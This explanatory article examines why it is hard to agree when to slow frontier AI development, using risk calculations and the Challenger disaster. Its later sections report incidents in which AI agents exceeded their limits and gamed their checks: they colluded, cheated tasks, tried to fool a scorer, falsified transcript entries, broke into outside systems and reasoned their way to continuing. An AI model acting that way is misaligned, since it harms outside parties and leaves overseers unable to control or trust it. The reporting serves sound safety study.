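# Why it is hard to agree when to slow AI development: the "until things go badly, they go great" problem

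## What a coordinated slowdown is, and why its timing is in dispute

In a coordinated slowdown of artificial intelligence (AI), several developers or their governments act together to slow the improvement of the most capable AI models. In 2022 the idea had few open supporters. By September 2026 leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind, four of the main developers, had spoken in favor of some version of it. They had not agreed on when to begin, how much to slow down, or how to recognize that it was time.

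A doctor's office might use an AI model to write up notes after each appointment. A new version makes fewer mistakes with drug names, so the doctor switches, the notes get better and nothing bad happens. A few months later, the same thing happens with another new version. These models are general-purpose, so a version that writes better notes is often also better at programming, finding security flaws and working without supervision. At some point there may be a danger threshold, a level of capability at which a flaw in the model, or a malicious user, could cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows where that threshold lies, and some people doubt that it is anywhere near. But even someone who is sure it exists will find it hard to object to the next version, because it looks much like the last one, which was an improvement. The phrase "until things go badly, they go great" refers to this argument.

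### How frontier models improve

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. To build one, developers first pretrain a network, using software that adjusts billions of numbers in it until it predicts text well. In post-training, they use examples, ratings and tasks with checkable answers to train the network to follow instructions and carry out long jobs, such as repairing a program. Then they test the model and either release it or keep it for their own use. All of this takes computing power, or compute, which a company divides among training, research experiments and serving its customers. The next model is better because the company used more compute or found better data or a more efficient method.

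A model's capability is what it can do, and its alignment is how closely it pursues what its developers and users intend. Capability can rise while alignment stays the same, and most people who want a slowdown want it to give alignment work time to catch up.

Until recently, people did nearly all of the research behind each new AI model, so the speed of human work limited how soon one generation could follow another. Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones, loosens that limit. In its mildest form, a model writes code under an engineer's direction. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). At the other extreme, models do everything from generating training data to designing the tests.

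In August 2026, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond thought that several US companies were close to that far end. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reprinted his argument in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Hammond wrote that human slowness had acted as a buffer between releases, giving researchers time to probe a new model and everyone else time to repair their software. With the loop fully automated, he expected a jump in capability that had recently taken three to six months to take a day at most. This is only a projection, and a steep one. If it is even partly right, choosing which step to stop at gets harder, because several steps could go by before anyone had finished examining the first.

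### Slowing, pausing and pacing

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in how fast AI capabilities improve. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at the AI Impacts project, used the idea broadly to include a general fall in funding, a shift of effort from riskier research to other research, and a halt to particular kinds of work until there is strong confidence in their safety.

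A pause is a slowdown in which improvement stops for a time. It needs a start date and an end date, and somebody has to defend both. Pacing, a term in use since 2026, means choosing the speed of frontier development without halting it. Daniel Eth, a writer on AI safety whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared a pause to braking a car, and pacing to choosing not to attach a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour.

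Pausing and pacing are not always distinct. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, define pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level come into existence within a jurisdiction. The first method they list is a temporary pause, as a stopgap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the term for an approach in which training continues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so.

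People who want a slowdown can also have very different speeds in mind. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, said that most signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown in which progress would still become much faster than it was in August 2026, though not as fast as it might otherwise be. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes cutting progress to between roughly a fifth and a tenth of its 2025 rate. People would still have to agree on the rate, but the post argues that they would not have to time the slowdown, because it could begin at once and last until superintelligence arrives.

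### Why acting alone may only cost a company its place

Any leading developer could slow down tomorrow, but it could not slow progress at the frontier alone. If every company but one judges the next step too dangerous, the remaining company can still take it, and the same model arrives a little later from the developer that worried least. Meanwhile, the companies that held back lose customers, staff and investors. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all held back. Countries face the same problem. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones, after which the Chinese projects would pull ahead.

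Whether it is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous the technology is, as Grace showed with a toy game. Two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. Grace then added a chance that if either player builds, each loses ten units. The payoffs to one player are as follows.

| Chance of destruction | Build, rival holds back | Both hold back | Both build | Hold back, rival builds | Best choice |
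|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | 0 | −1 | −10 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 50% | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 | Do what the rival does |
| 100% | −11 | 0 | −11 | −10 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

With these payoffs, building is always the better choice when the chance of destruction is below 45%, and never when it is above 90%. In between, each player should do what the other does. Grace made the numbers up and notes that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of the research. If the loss is raised from ten units to ninety, the lower boundary falls from 45% to 9%. The upper boundary stays the same because, in this game, a rival who builds has already put everything at risk, so holding back makes no one safer. This is the argument against stopping alone, and it depends on the disputable assumption that a second builder adds nothing to the danger.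 An agreement is most valuable in the middle range, where two players who trust each other to hold back have no reason to break it, but two who don't will both build.

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks the danger is already too great for the dilemma to apply. In a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted in August 2026, Irving wrote that no one could rationally be doing capabilities research at a frontier lab, and that one lab stopping would make it easier for the others to stop. Irving granted that this depends on how bad the situation is. Mowshowitz did not agree, but was much less sure than two weeks earlier. Grace objects that the people who call coordination hopeless have barely tried it. In a 2026 post on the AI Impacts blog, Grace asked whether the heads of the AI companies, who are rich, powerful and in some cases famously persuasive, had even tried to talk to China's leadership.

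### The calls to slow down

When Grace wrote the first of those essays, in December 2022, most people worried about extinction from AI had dismissed slowing its development as futile or extreme. The subject was in the news three months later, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), on March 22. It called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Under the proposal, the pause would be public and verifiable and cover all the key actors, and governments would impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules.

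The letter drew 31,810 signatures, but the leading labs did not pause. It quoted OpenAI's remark that "at some point" the most advanced projects might need to agree to limit the growth of their training compute, and replied, "That point is now." Amodei still thinks 2023 was the wrong time. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. In September 2025 the institute published a broader statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it is safe. It has 134,015 signatures.

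In 2026, calls for a slowdown began to come from inside AI companies. Axios traces the change to a series of disclosures. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June, the company called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The US government was already intervening on individual models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had withdrawn two models for several weeks to comply with export controls.

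On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories wrote that AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

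The letter's signers wanted the means to slow down later and took no position on slowing down now. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thought this was the main reason so many people could sign. Ball signed but said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. OpenAI endorsed the letter, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which is close to what it had been saying in 2023. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably be fatal, called the wording soft-pedaling.

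The signatures are better evidence that senior people are worried than that most staff are. According to a tally that Mowshowitz reprinted, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the evening of July 28. But the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

Others wanted action sooner. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that the time for a pause had come. On September 4, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to set up a pacing framework among themselves immediately, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

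On September 12, the heads of several AI companies publicly backed a slowdown, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. At ten in the morning, Amodei published an essay with a plan that runs from outside evaluators inside each company to a global agreement. Elon Musk of SpaceX, who had stayed out of earlier calls, endorsed it within about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed at half past twelve and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at seven. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start pacing themselves without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the proposal was a bid to capture the regulators. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, and that Altman said progress would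 still be rapid, only slower than it could be.

### Where danger begins, how anyone would know, and who must act

These disputes mix three separate questions, one of which is where danger begins. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months of the September essay, a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the internet. Ball, who signed the same letter, expects things to go extraordinarily well given moderate prudence. They disagree about what future models will be able to do and how they will behave, and no treaty or voting rule would resolve that disagreement.

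Two people could agree on what level of capability would be dangerous and still have no way of telling whether the newest model had reached it, because capability is getting harder to measure. Hammond pointed out that METR, an organization that tests frontier models, could not assess the models' ability to work autonomously on tasks longer than about 13 hours. Future behavior is hard to assess too. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the July letter as Xerxes said that researchers can test whether a model behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

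Even if the danger is obvious to everyone, it may still be unclear who must slow down together. Amodei thinks the democracies can go first, but only as far as their lead allows. Lifland and colleagues think the United States has more room to slow down than that, because a slowdown there would slow China as well. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, and can steal American methods. Lifland and colleagues also believe the US government could require a domestic slowdown today with almost no preparation.

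## Why a run of good results says little about the next step

If everyone could see that an AI model would kill whoever built it, stopping would take very little coordination. Grace compared building such a model to eating sand, which people all over the world avoid without a treaty because almost nobody would gain from it and almost everybody knows that. If advanced AI is that dangerous, Grace argued, good information could achieve much of what an agreement would.

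A commenter on the essay replied that the choice people actually face is whether to build an AI 1% better than the best one so far. That usually goes well, as it did for the doctor, unless the step crosses the danger threshold. A halt comes only when enough of the people who could enforce one think the next 1% will do more harm than good on average. The commenter thought people would most likely underestimate the danger and see the fatal step as a mildly better chatbot.

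Another reader objected that, by the same reasoning, regulators could make nuclear safety rules 1% cheaper to comply with, see no accident, and repeat until nuclear power was cheap. The reader did not believe that would work. Someone else replied that small steps take different amounts of effort in the two cases. Changing a regulation by 1% is about as hard as changing it by 10%, whereas a research lab makes 1% improvements as part of its normal work.

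That answer also helps explain why some of the valuable technologies Grace lists moved slowly. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. A vaccine trial cannot start without approval, so it doesn't happen if nobody acts, whereas AI developers will build the next model unless somebody intervenes.

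### What eighteen safe steps can support

Suppose that exactly one of the next 20 improvements in AI is catastrophic, and that it is equally likely to be any of them. The risk of the first step is 1 in 20, or 5%. If that step goes well, the bad one must be among the other 19, so the next risk is 1 in 19. After k safe steps the risk is 1/(20 − k), so it rises with every good result, reaching 10% after ten steps and 50% after eighteen.

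Now suppose that every step carries the same risk and nobody knows how large it is. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for cases like this. It treats every possible value of the risk, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely before the first step. Averaged over all those values, the chance of n safe steps in a row is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + 1 in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that the next step is safe after n safe steps, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The risk of the next step is therefore 1/(n + 2). It starts at 50%, because there is no information yet, and falls to 8.3% after ten safe steps and 5% after eighteen.

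After nine safe steps, the two calculations both give 1 in 11. After eighteen, they differ by a factor of ten. Two people could watch the same eighteen releases, agree about how well each one went, and reach opposite views of the nineteenth. More good results of the same kind would widen their disagreement.

Neither calculation covers someone who doubts that a catastrophic step is nearby. If that person thinks it equally likely that one of the 20 steps is catastrophic and that none is, their estimate of the risk of the next step after k safe ones is 0.5/(20 − 0.5k).

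| Safe steps so far | One of the 20 steps is catastrophic | Even odds that one of the 20 is | Same unknown risk every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 9 | 9.1% | 3.2% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| 18 | 50% | 4.5% | 5% |

After 18 safe steps, the doubter's estimate of the chance that one of the 20 steps is catastrophic has fallen from 50% to 9%. But the next step is nearly twice as risky as the first one was, because a catastrophic step, if there is one, must be one of the two that remain. So the doubter can be right to feel more confident about the whole series and still have reason to be more careful about each step.

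A constant risk is a natural assumption for doing the same thing repeatedly, like crossing the same road. But each new frontier model is more capable than the last, so developing them is more like walking towards a cliff edge in fog, and the calculation with a hidden bad step fits better. The number 20 in that calculation is invented, however. If the bad step were hidden among 1,000, the risk after eighteen safe ones would be 1 in 982, hardly more than the 1 in 1,000 at the start. The risk rises steeply only near the end of the series, and a count of past successes doesn't show how long the series is.

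### When a step is worth taking

Whether a risk of 5% or 10% is acceptable depends on what people stand to gain and lose. Let p be the probability that the next step is catastrophic, B the benefit if it is not, and L the loss if it is. The step's expected value is (1 − p)B − pL, which is positive when p is less than B/(B + L).

Suppose a safe step gains B = 1 and a catastrophic one loses L = 9, so a step is worth taking if its risk is below 10%. If exactly one of 20 steps is catastrophic, and each step so far has gone well, the risk rises from 5% at the first step to 9.1% at the tenth. Each of those ten steps is worth taking, and the eleventh, at exactly 10%, breaks even. But there is a 50% chance that the catastrophic step is among the first ten, so someone who approves only good bets can still accept a 50% risk of catastrophe overall.

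A person who takes the ten steps and then stops comes out 2.75 units ahead on average, because a loss of 9 only cancels the gains from nine good steps. The example uses a small L so that the steps pass. Few people who worry about human extinction would set the loss that low. With L = 19, the first step only breaks even and all the later ones fail. With L = 999, the limit is 0.1%, and the first step is already fifty times too risky. Laplace's rule is not much more permissive, since a person using it with L = 999 would need to see 998 safe steps before the next one broke even.

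For anyone who puts the loss that high, the number of good results so far barely matters. To accept a step, they would need another reason to think the risk is tiny, such as an understanding of how the model works or proof that it cannot do the harmful thing. Without that, they should have refused every earlier step too, including the ones that turned out fine, which is uncomfortable to defend to people who benefited from those steps, such as the doctor whose notes have just improved.

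People who set the loss lower can still disagree, because they read the record differently. With L = 9 and eighteen safe steps behind them, someone who assumes a constant risk puts the next step at 5% and goes ahead. Someone who assumes a hidden bad step puts it at 50%, five times the limit. They might want exactly the same things for the world. (A company that keeps much of the benefit and bears little of the loss will set its limit higher than either of them.)

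Taking smaller steps does not reduce the total risk if nothing else changes. Dividing the same stretch of progress into 200 steps instead of 20 cuts the risk of the first step from 5% to 0.5%, but it also cuts the benefit by the same factor, and there are ten times as many steps to take. However, a 0.5% risk is easier to accept, particularly for someone who looks only at the next step.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

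On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger exploded 73 seconds after takeoff on the shuttle program's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's solid-fuel rockets against hot gas. On several earlier flights, gas had eroded the rings or leaked past them, but the shuttle had returned safely each time.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, Richard Feynman described how NASA officials took O-ring erosion on earlier flights as evidence of safety. Engineers had designed the rings not to erode at all. On one flight, erosion had gone a third of the way through a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose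 beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built to carry. The bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Nobody understood why some joints eroded more than others, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

Feynman compared relying on the earlier shuttle flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next". If nobody spins the cylinder between shots, the game works like the example of the hidden bad step, but with six steps instead of twenty.

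Estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The 24 safe flights before Challenger gave little reason to prefer either estimate, because such a run was likely under both. Its chance was 79% if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, and almost 100% if the risk was 1 in 100,000.

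The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used what NASA had learned over 30 years to recalculate how dangerous the early flights had been. Its estimate of the risk on the first flight was 1 in 12, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). Even at that risk, about one program in eight would complete 24 flights without losing a shuttle. Benjamin and colleagues also found that the recalculated risk just before Challenger's last launch was about five times higher than a detailed analysis at the time would have predicted.

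Feynman accepted that flight records provide some evidence about risk. A run of perfect flights shows only that the risk per flight is probably smaller than about one in the number of flights. But if the risk is substantial, troubles and near failures should appear before long, as they did with the shuttle. NASA treated a record full of warnings as a clean one because it counted whether the shuttle returned and gave little weight to the condition of the seals. AI developers also have near failures, and people interpret those in conflicting ways too.

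Feynman also found that NASA's standards had slipped. Aviation regulators count any crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure, and they allow engines to run for a given time only if two sample engines have each run twice that long without failure. NASA began with that rule, but by the time of the accident it was letting certain blades run for up to 1,375 seconds at full power, the running time at which inspectors had first found cracks. Then it stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only blades that broke completely, which no engine's blades had ever done.

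The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) spent years on the documents for *The Challenger Launch Decision* and found that the people who made the disastrous mistake were mostly following the ordinary practices of their organization. She rejected the usual account that reckless managers had overruled honest engineers to keep to a schedule. Information stayed within separate groups, and people minimized or explained away unwelcome test results. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, meaning that departures from a safety standard gradually become the standard.

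According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added heat-resistant putty as a further seal to address the O-ring problem. The fix seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, and NASA gradually came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Engineers warned about the cold forecast for Challenger's last launch, but they did not have enough data to persuade managers that flying was unsafe. By then, the people who wanted to stop had to prove that a launch was unsafe, and the previous 24 flights were evidence that it was safe.

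Past success is most informative when the same vehicle is used repeatedly, and NASA was flying much the same shuttle each time. AI developers, by contrast, replace their models with more powerful ones every few months. If 24 shuttle flights showed so little about the 25th, 24 releases of steadily more capable models should show even less about the next, unless developers are learning something from them beyond the fact that nothing terrible happened.

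### Whether developers can learn their way to safety

People who favor gradual release, as OpenAI does in *How we think about safety and alignment*, say its purpose is to learn from each model. The company used to expect AI that matches people at most intellectual work to arrive in a sudden jump, so it treated its early models with more caution than their abilities warranted. In 2019 it held back GPT-2, a small text generator, over fears of misuse. It now sees progress as a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and argues that developers can make each one safe by studying how people use the previous one and what goes wrong. Releasing models in small steps also gives everyone else time to adapt. On this view, the calculations above are wrong to treat the risk of each step as fixed in advance, because every release gives developers a chance to reduce it.

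There is some evidence that developers can find and fix a model's problems by using it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a few employees began using a model built to work on its own for long periods, it misbehaved in ways that none of the company's tests had caught. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, and added monitoring that follows a whole series of actions instead of judging each one separately. Then it restored limited access. The company says it has seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since. It isn't obvious that OpenAI could have come up with the new tests just by thinking in advance.

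How much it helps to learn from earlier steps depends on how fast the lessons reduce the risk. Suppose each of twenty steps would carry a 5% risk if developers learned nothing.

| How quickly lessons cut the risk | Risk of the twentieth step | Chance of catastrophe over all twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5% | 64% |
| By half every forty steps | 3.6% | 58% |
| By half every five steps | 0.4% | 31% |
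| By half every step | almost zero | 10% |

At the fastest rate here, the total risk would stay near 10% however many more steps followed, so gradual release could help a great deal. It would barely help at the slowest rate, which comes from rockets. Benjamin and colleagues found that for several families of launch vehicles, the chance of losing the vehicle fell by half after about 40 flights. AI developers might learn much faster, since a single release gives them millions of conversations to study, but they might also need to. If the underlying risk is rising as models become more capable, as in the example with one bad step in 20, they would have to learn enough to remove nine-tenths of the risk by the nineteenth step just to hold it at 5%.

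Rocket builders learned at even that rate only because they fixed the cause of each failure once they found it. Thor, the predecessor of the American Delta rocket, failed in five of its first ten launches. Engineers replaced the parts that had proved unreliable, and by Delta's first flight they had removed most of the hidden faults. So lessons can carry over to a new design, at least one made largely of parts that engineers already know well.

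The shuttle, by contrast, did not become safer with more flights unless somebody understood what was wrong and changed it. Hamlin found that its risk barely improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main causes. The risk then fell in large steps, mostly after a disaster had made a cause impossible to overlook. The redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40%, and the changes after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 cut it by about 35%. Between those two changes, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the fuel tank's insulating foam, to comply with a federal directive. More debris then struck the shuttle, and the risk rose by about 80%.

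Both kinds of learning also depended on people surviving the failures. Between 1957 and 1999, launch vehicles failed 390 times in 4,378 attempts worldwide, and each time people were left to investigate. An AI catastrophe on the scale people worry about might leave no chance to redesign anything. For gradual release to work, it therefore has to reveal the dangerous fault in a milder form first.

The main point of disagreement is probably whether gradual release will reveal serious failures while they can still be fixed. A model that is too weak to deceive its testers cannot show them what successful deception looks like, however many people use it. Amodei's argument that a pause in 2023 would have come too early relies on much the same point. A model that is too strong may do irreparable harm the first time it deceives them. Between the two there may be a range in which models are capable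 enough to deceive testers but not to do irreparable harm. Gradual release works if that range exists, and if developers take small enough steps to land in it and stay there long enough to find the cause of the failure and fix it. If Hammond is right that full automation could compress months of progress into a day, developers could pass through the range before anyone had read the test results.

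In the same post, OpenAI cautions that insights from earlier models are "not definitive" for later ones, particularly if the training method changes. It also foresees models whose risks would be unacceptable even given their benefits, and suggests testing those in secure settings or giving them only to trusted users. More recently, OpenAI has said it will advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop.

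Still, someone has to decide when a lesson is good enough to act on. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, criticized the company's post on this point, according to Fortune (2025). He thought it subtly favored releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The engineers who worried about the cold before Challenger's last flight faced a similar standard, and the evidence to meet it came only when the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after takeoff.

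## What has gone well and badly so far, and how people read it

AI's most striking successes of 2026 are in mathematics. Lee and Thompson (2026), in *The five most important debates in AI right now*, mention in passing that the leading AI companies have been using unreleased models to solve Millennium Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It also formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. In September, a team of Anthropic's agents had needed 11 days to do the same.

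Anyone can check a formalized proof by computer, so this kind of progress is hard to dispute. But only mathematicians and physicists gain from it directly, and most other people won't notice any effect for years.

In teaching, the results are mixed and much harder to see. Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its AI tutor in Sierra Leone raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That is more than a year of typical progress, and enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. The stronger pupils gained most. In October, Liu and colleagues reported a trial with 30 instructors at a US university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Learners in either trial could not have known how the tutor had affected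 them without a comparison group.

The economic gains are real but small so far. Economist Jason Furman estimated in November that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% if the accompanying stock market boom is included. Most of the construction money is spent on imports. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large", so the main winners to date may be builders, chipmakers and shareholders.

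"They go great" is therefore a fair description of AI's results in mathematics, but it overstates those in teaching. Stopping can be hard even if AI isn't going great everywhere, because the people who gain most from the next model will object to losing it, while students whose grades fell because of an AI tutor may not know they have anything to complain about.

### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

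On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity test tasks. An agent is a running copy of an AI model that can use software tools and work through many steps without help. Each agent had to break into a target program through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of text. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Perhaps a third of the tasks were impossible by the permitted route, and some agents had enough computing time to keep trying for days.

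Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, pieced together what happened next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety research organization. They spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts, records of what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked.

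Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some of them came across traces of other agents in a shared internal system and turned part of it into a message board. In less than a week, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without doing the task. They kept going because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had taken a shortcut. They were wrong about the scorer, but they spent most of their later effort trying to fool it. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents.

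The agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked. Roughly 700 took part. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board joined it, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was out of bounds and unethical.

The known damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no evidence of tampering with its public models. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that the agents were later found to have reached five customer datasets, a database and some source code, but that Hugging Face found no unauthorized change in any software it had shipped. Dubach adds that this does not show that the agents could not have made such a change,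 or that they saw nothing else. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

OpenAI was slow to notice that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) traced the origins of the breach to May 7, when the company was testing an unreleased model internally. Agents had been setting up unsanctioned message boards during training since that month, and on June 26 one of them gained administrator control of their shared internal system. The break-in at Hugging Face peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face detected it and announced it on July 16. The next day, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected any of its data. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and on July 20 the company found that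 the intruders were its agents. It has conceded that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

### What the investigators could not find out

OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered. The company and the investigators agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones that METR had already proposed for such cases. They left out the questions that matter most for predicting the next incident: how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

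The investigators could not test the research model that ran about 95% of the agents because they had no access to it. They also had far too much to read, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that ran the other 5%. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying about what it read, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

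The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. In about 7% of them, agents had falsified some entries, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out more careful forgeries. As far as their reasoning shows, the agents were trying to trick the scorer and gave little thought to people, but the same techniques would work on a record that people were relying on.

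### Anthropic's four break-ins

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test runs. On July 30 it reported that its models had broken into real outside systems in three incidents. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, in a set of transcripts it had missed in its first search. In all four, an outside partner had built the test, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and a misconfiguration had left internet access on. The table draws on Anthropic's assessment.

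| Model | What it did | How it treated its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library, then used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it | Kept writing that they were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copying user data and deleting records | Recognized the company as real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
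| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated outsiders | Took the internet for a replica, then realized its mistake and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | Not yet analyzed in depth |

At first, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It changed its mind in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with edited evidence. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to recognize that the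 system was real.

Mythos 5 seems to have reached the conclusion that would let it continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. Anthropic calls the other fault recklessness, meaning a readiness to keep working on a task even when that could cause harm. The internal research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it looked, because the model continued attacking in most of the reruns.

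These models did less than OpenAI's agents. Each worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. It later scanned 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found none as severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorized actions online. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

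### A fix that is hard to interpret

Developers respond to incidents by changing the model and testing it again, and the scores have improved a great deal. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2, released in November, used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reported the improvement.

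Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. This matters because a model might behave well only when it suspects a test.

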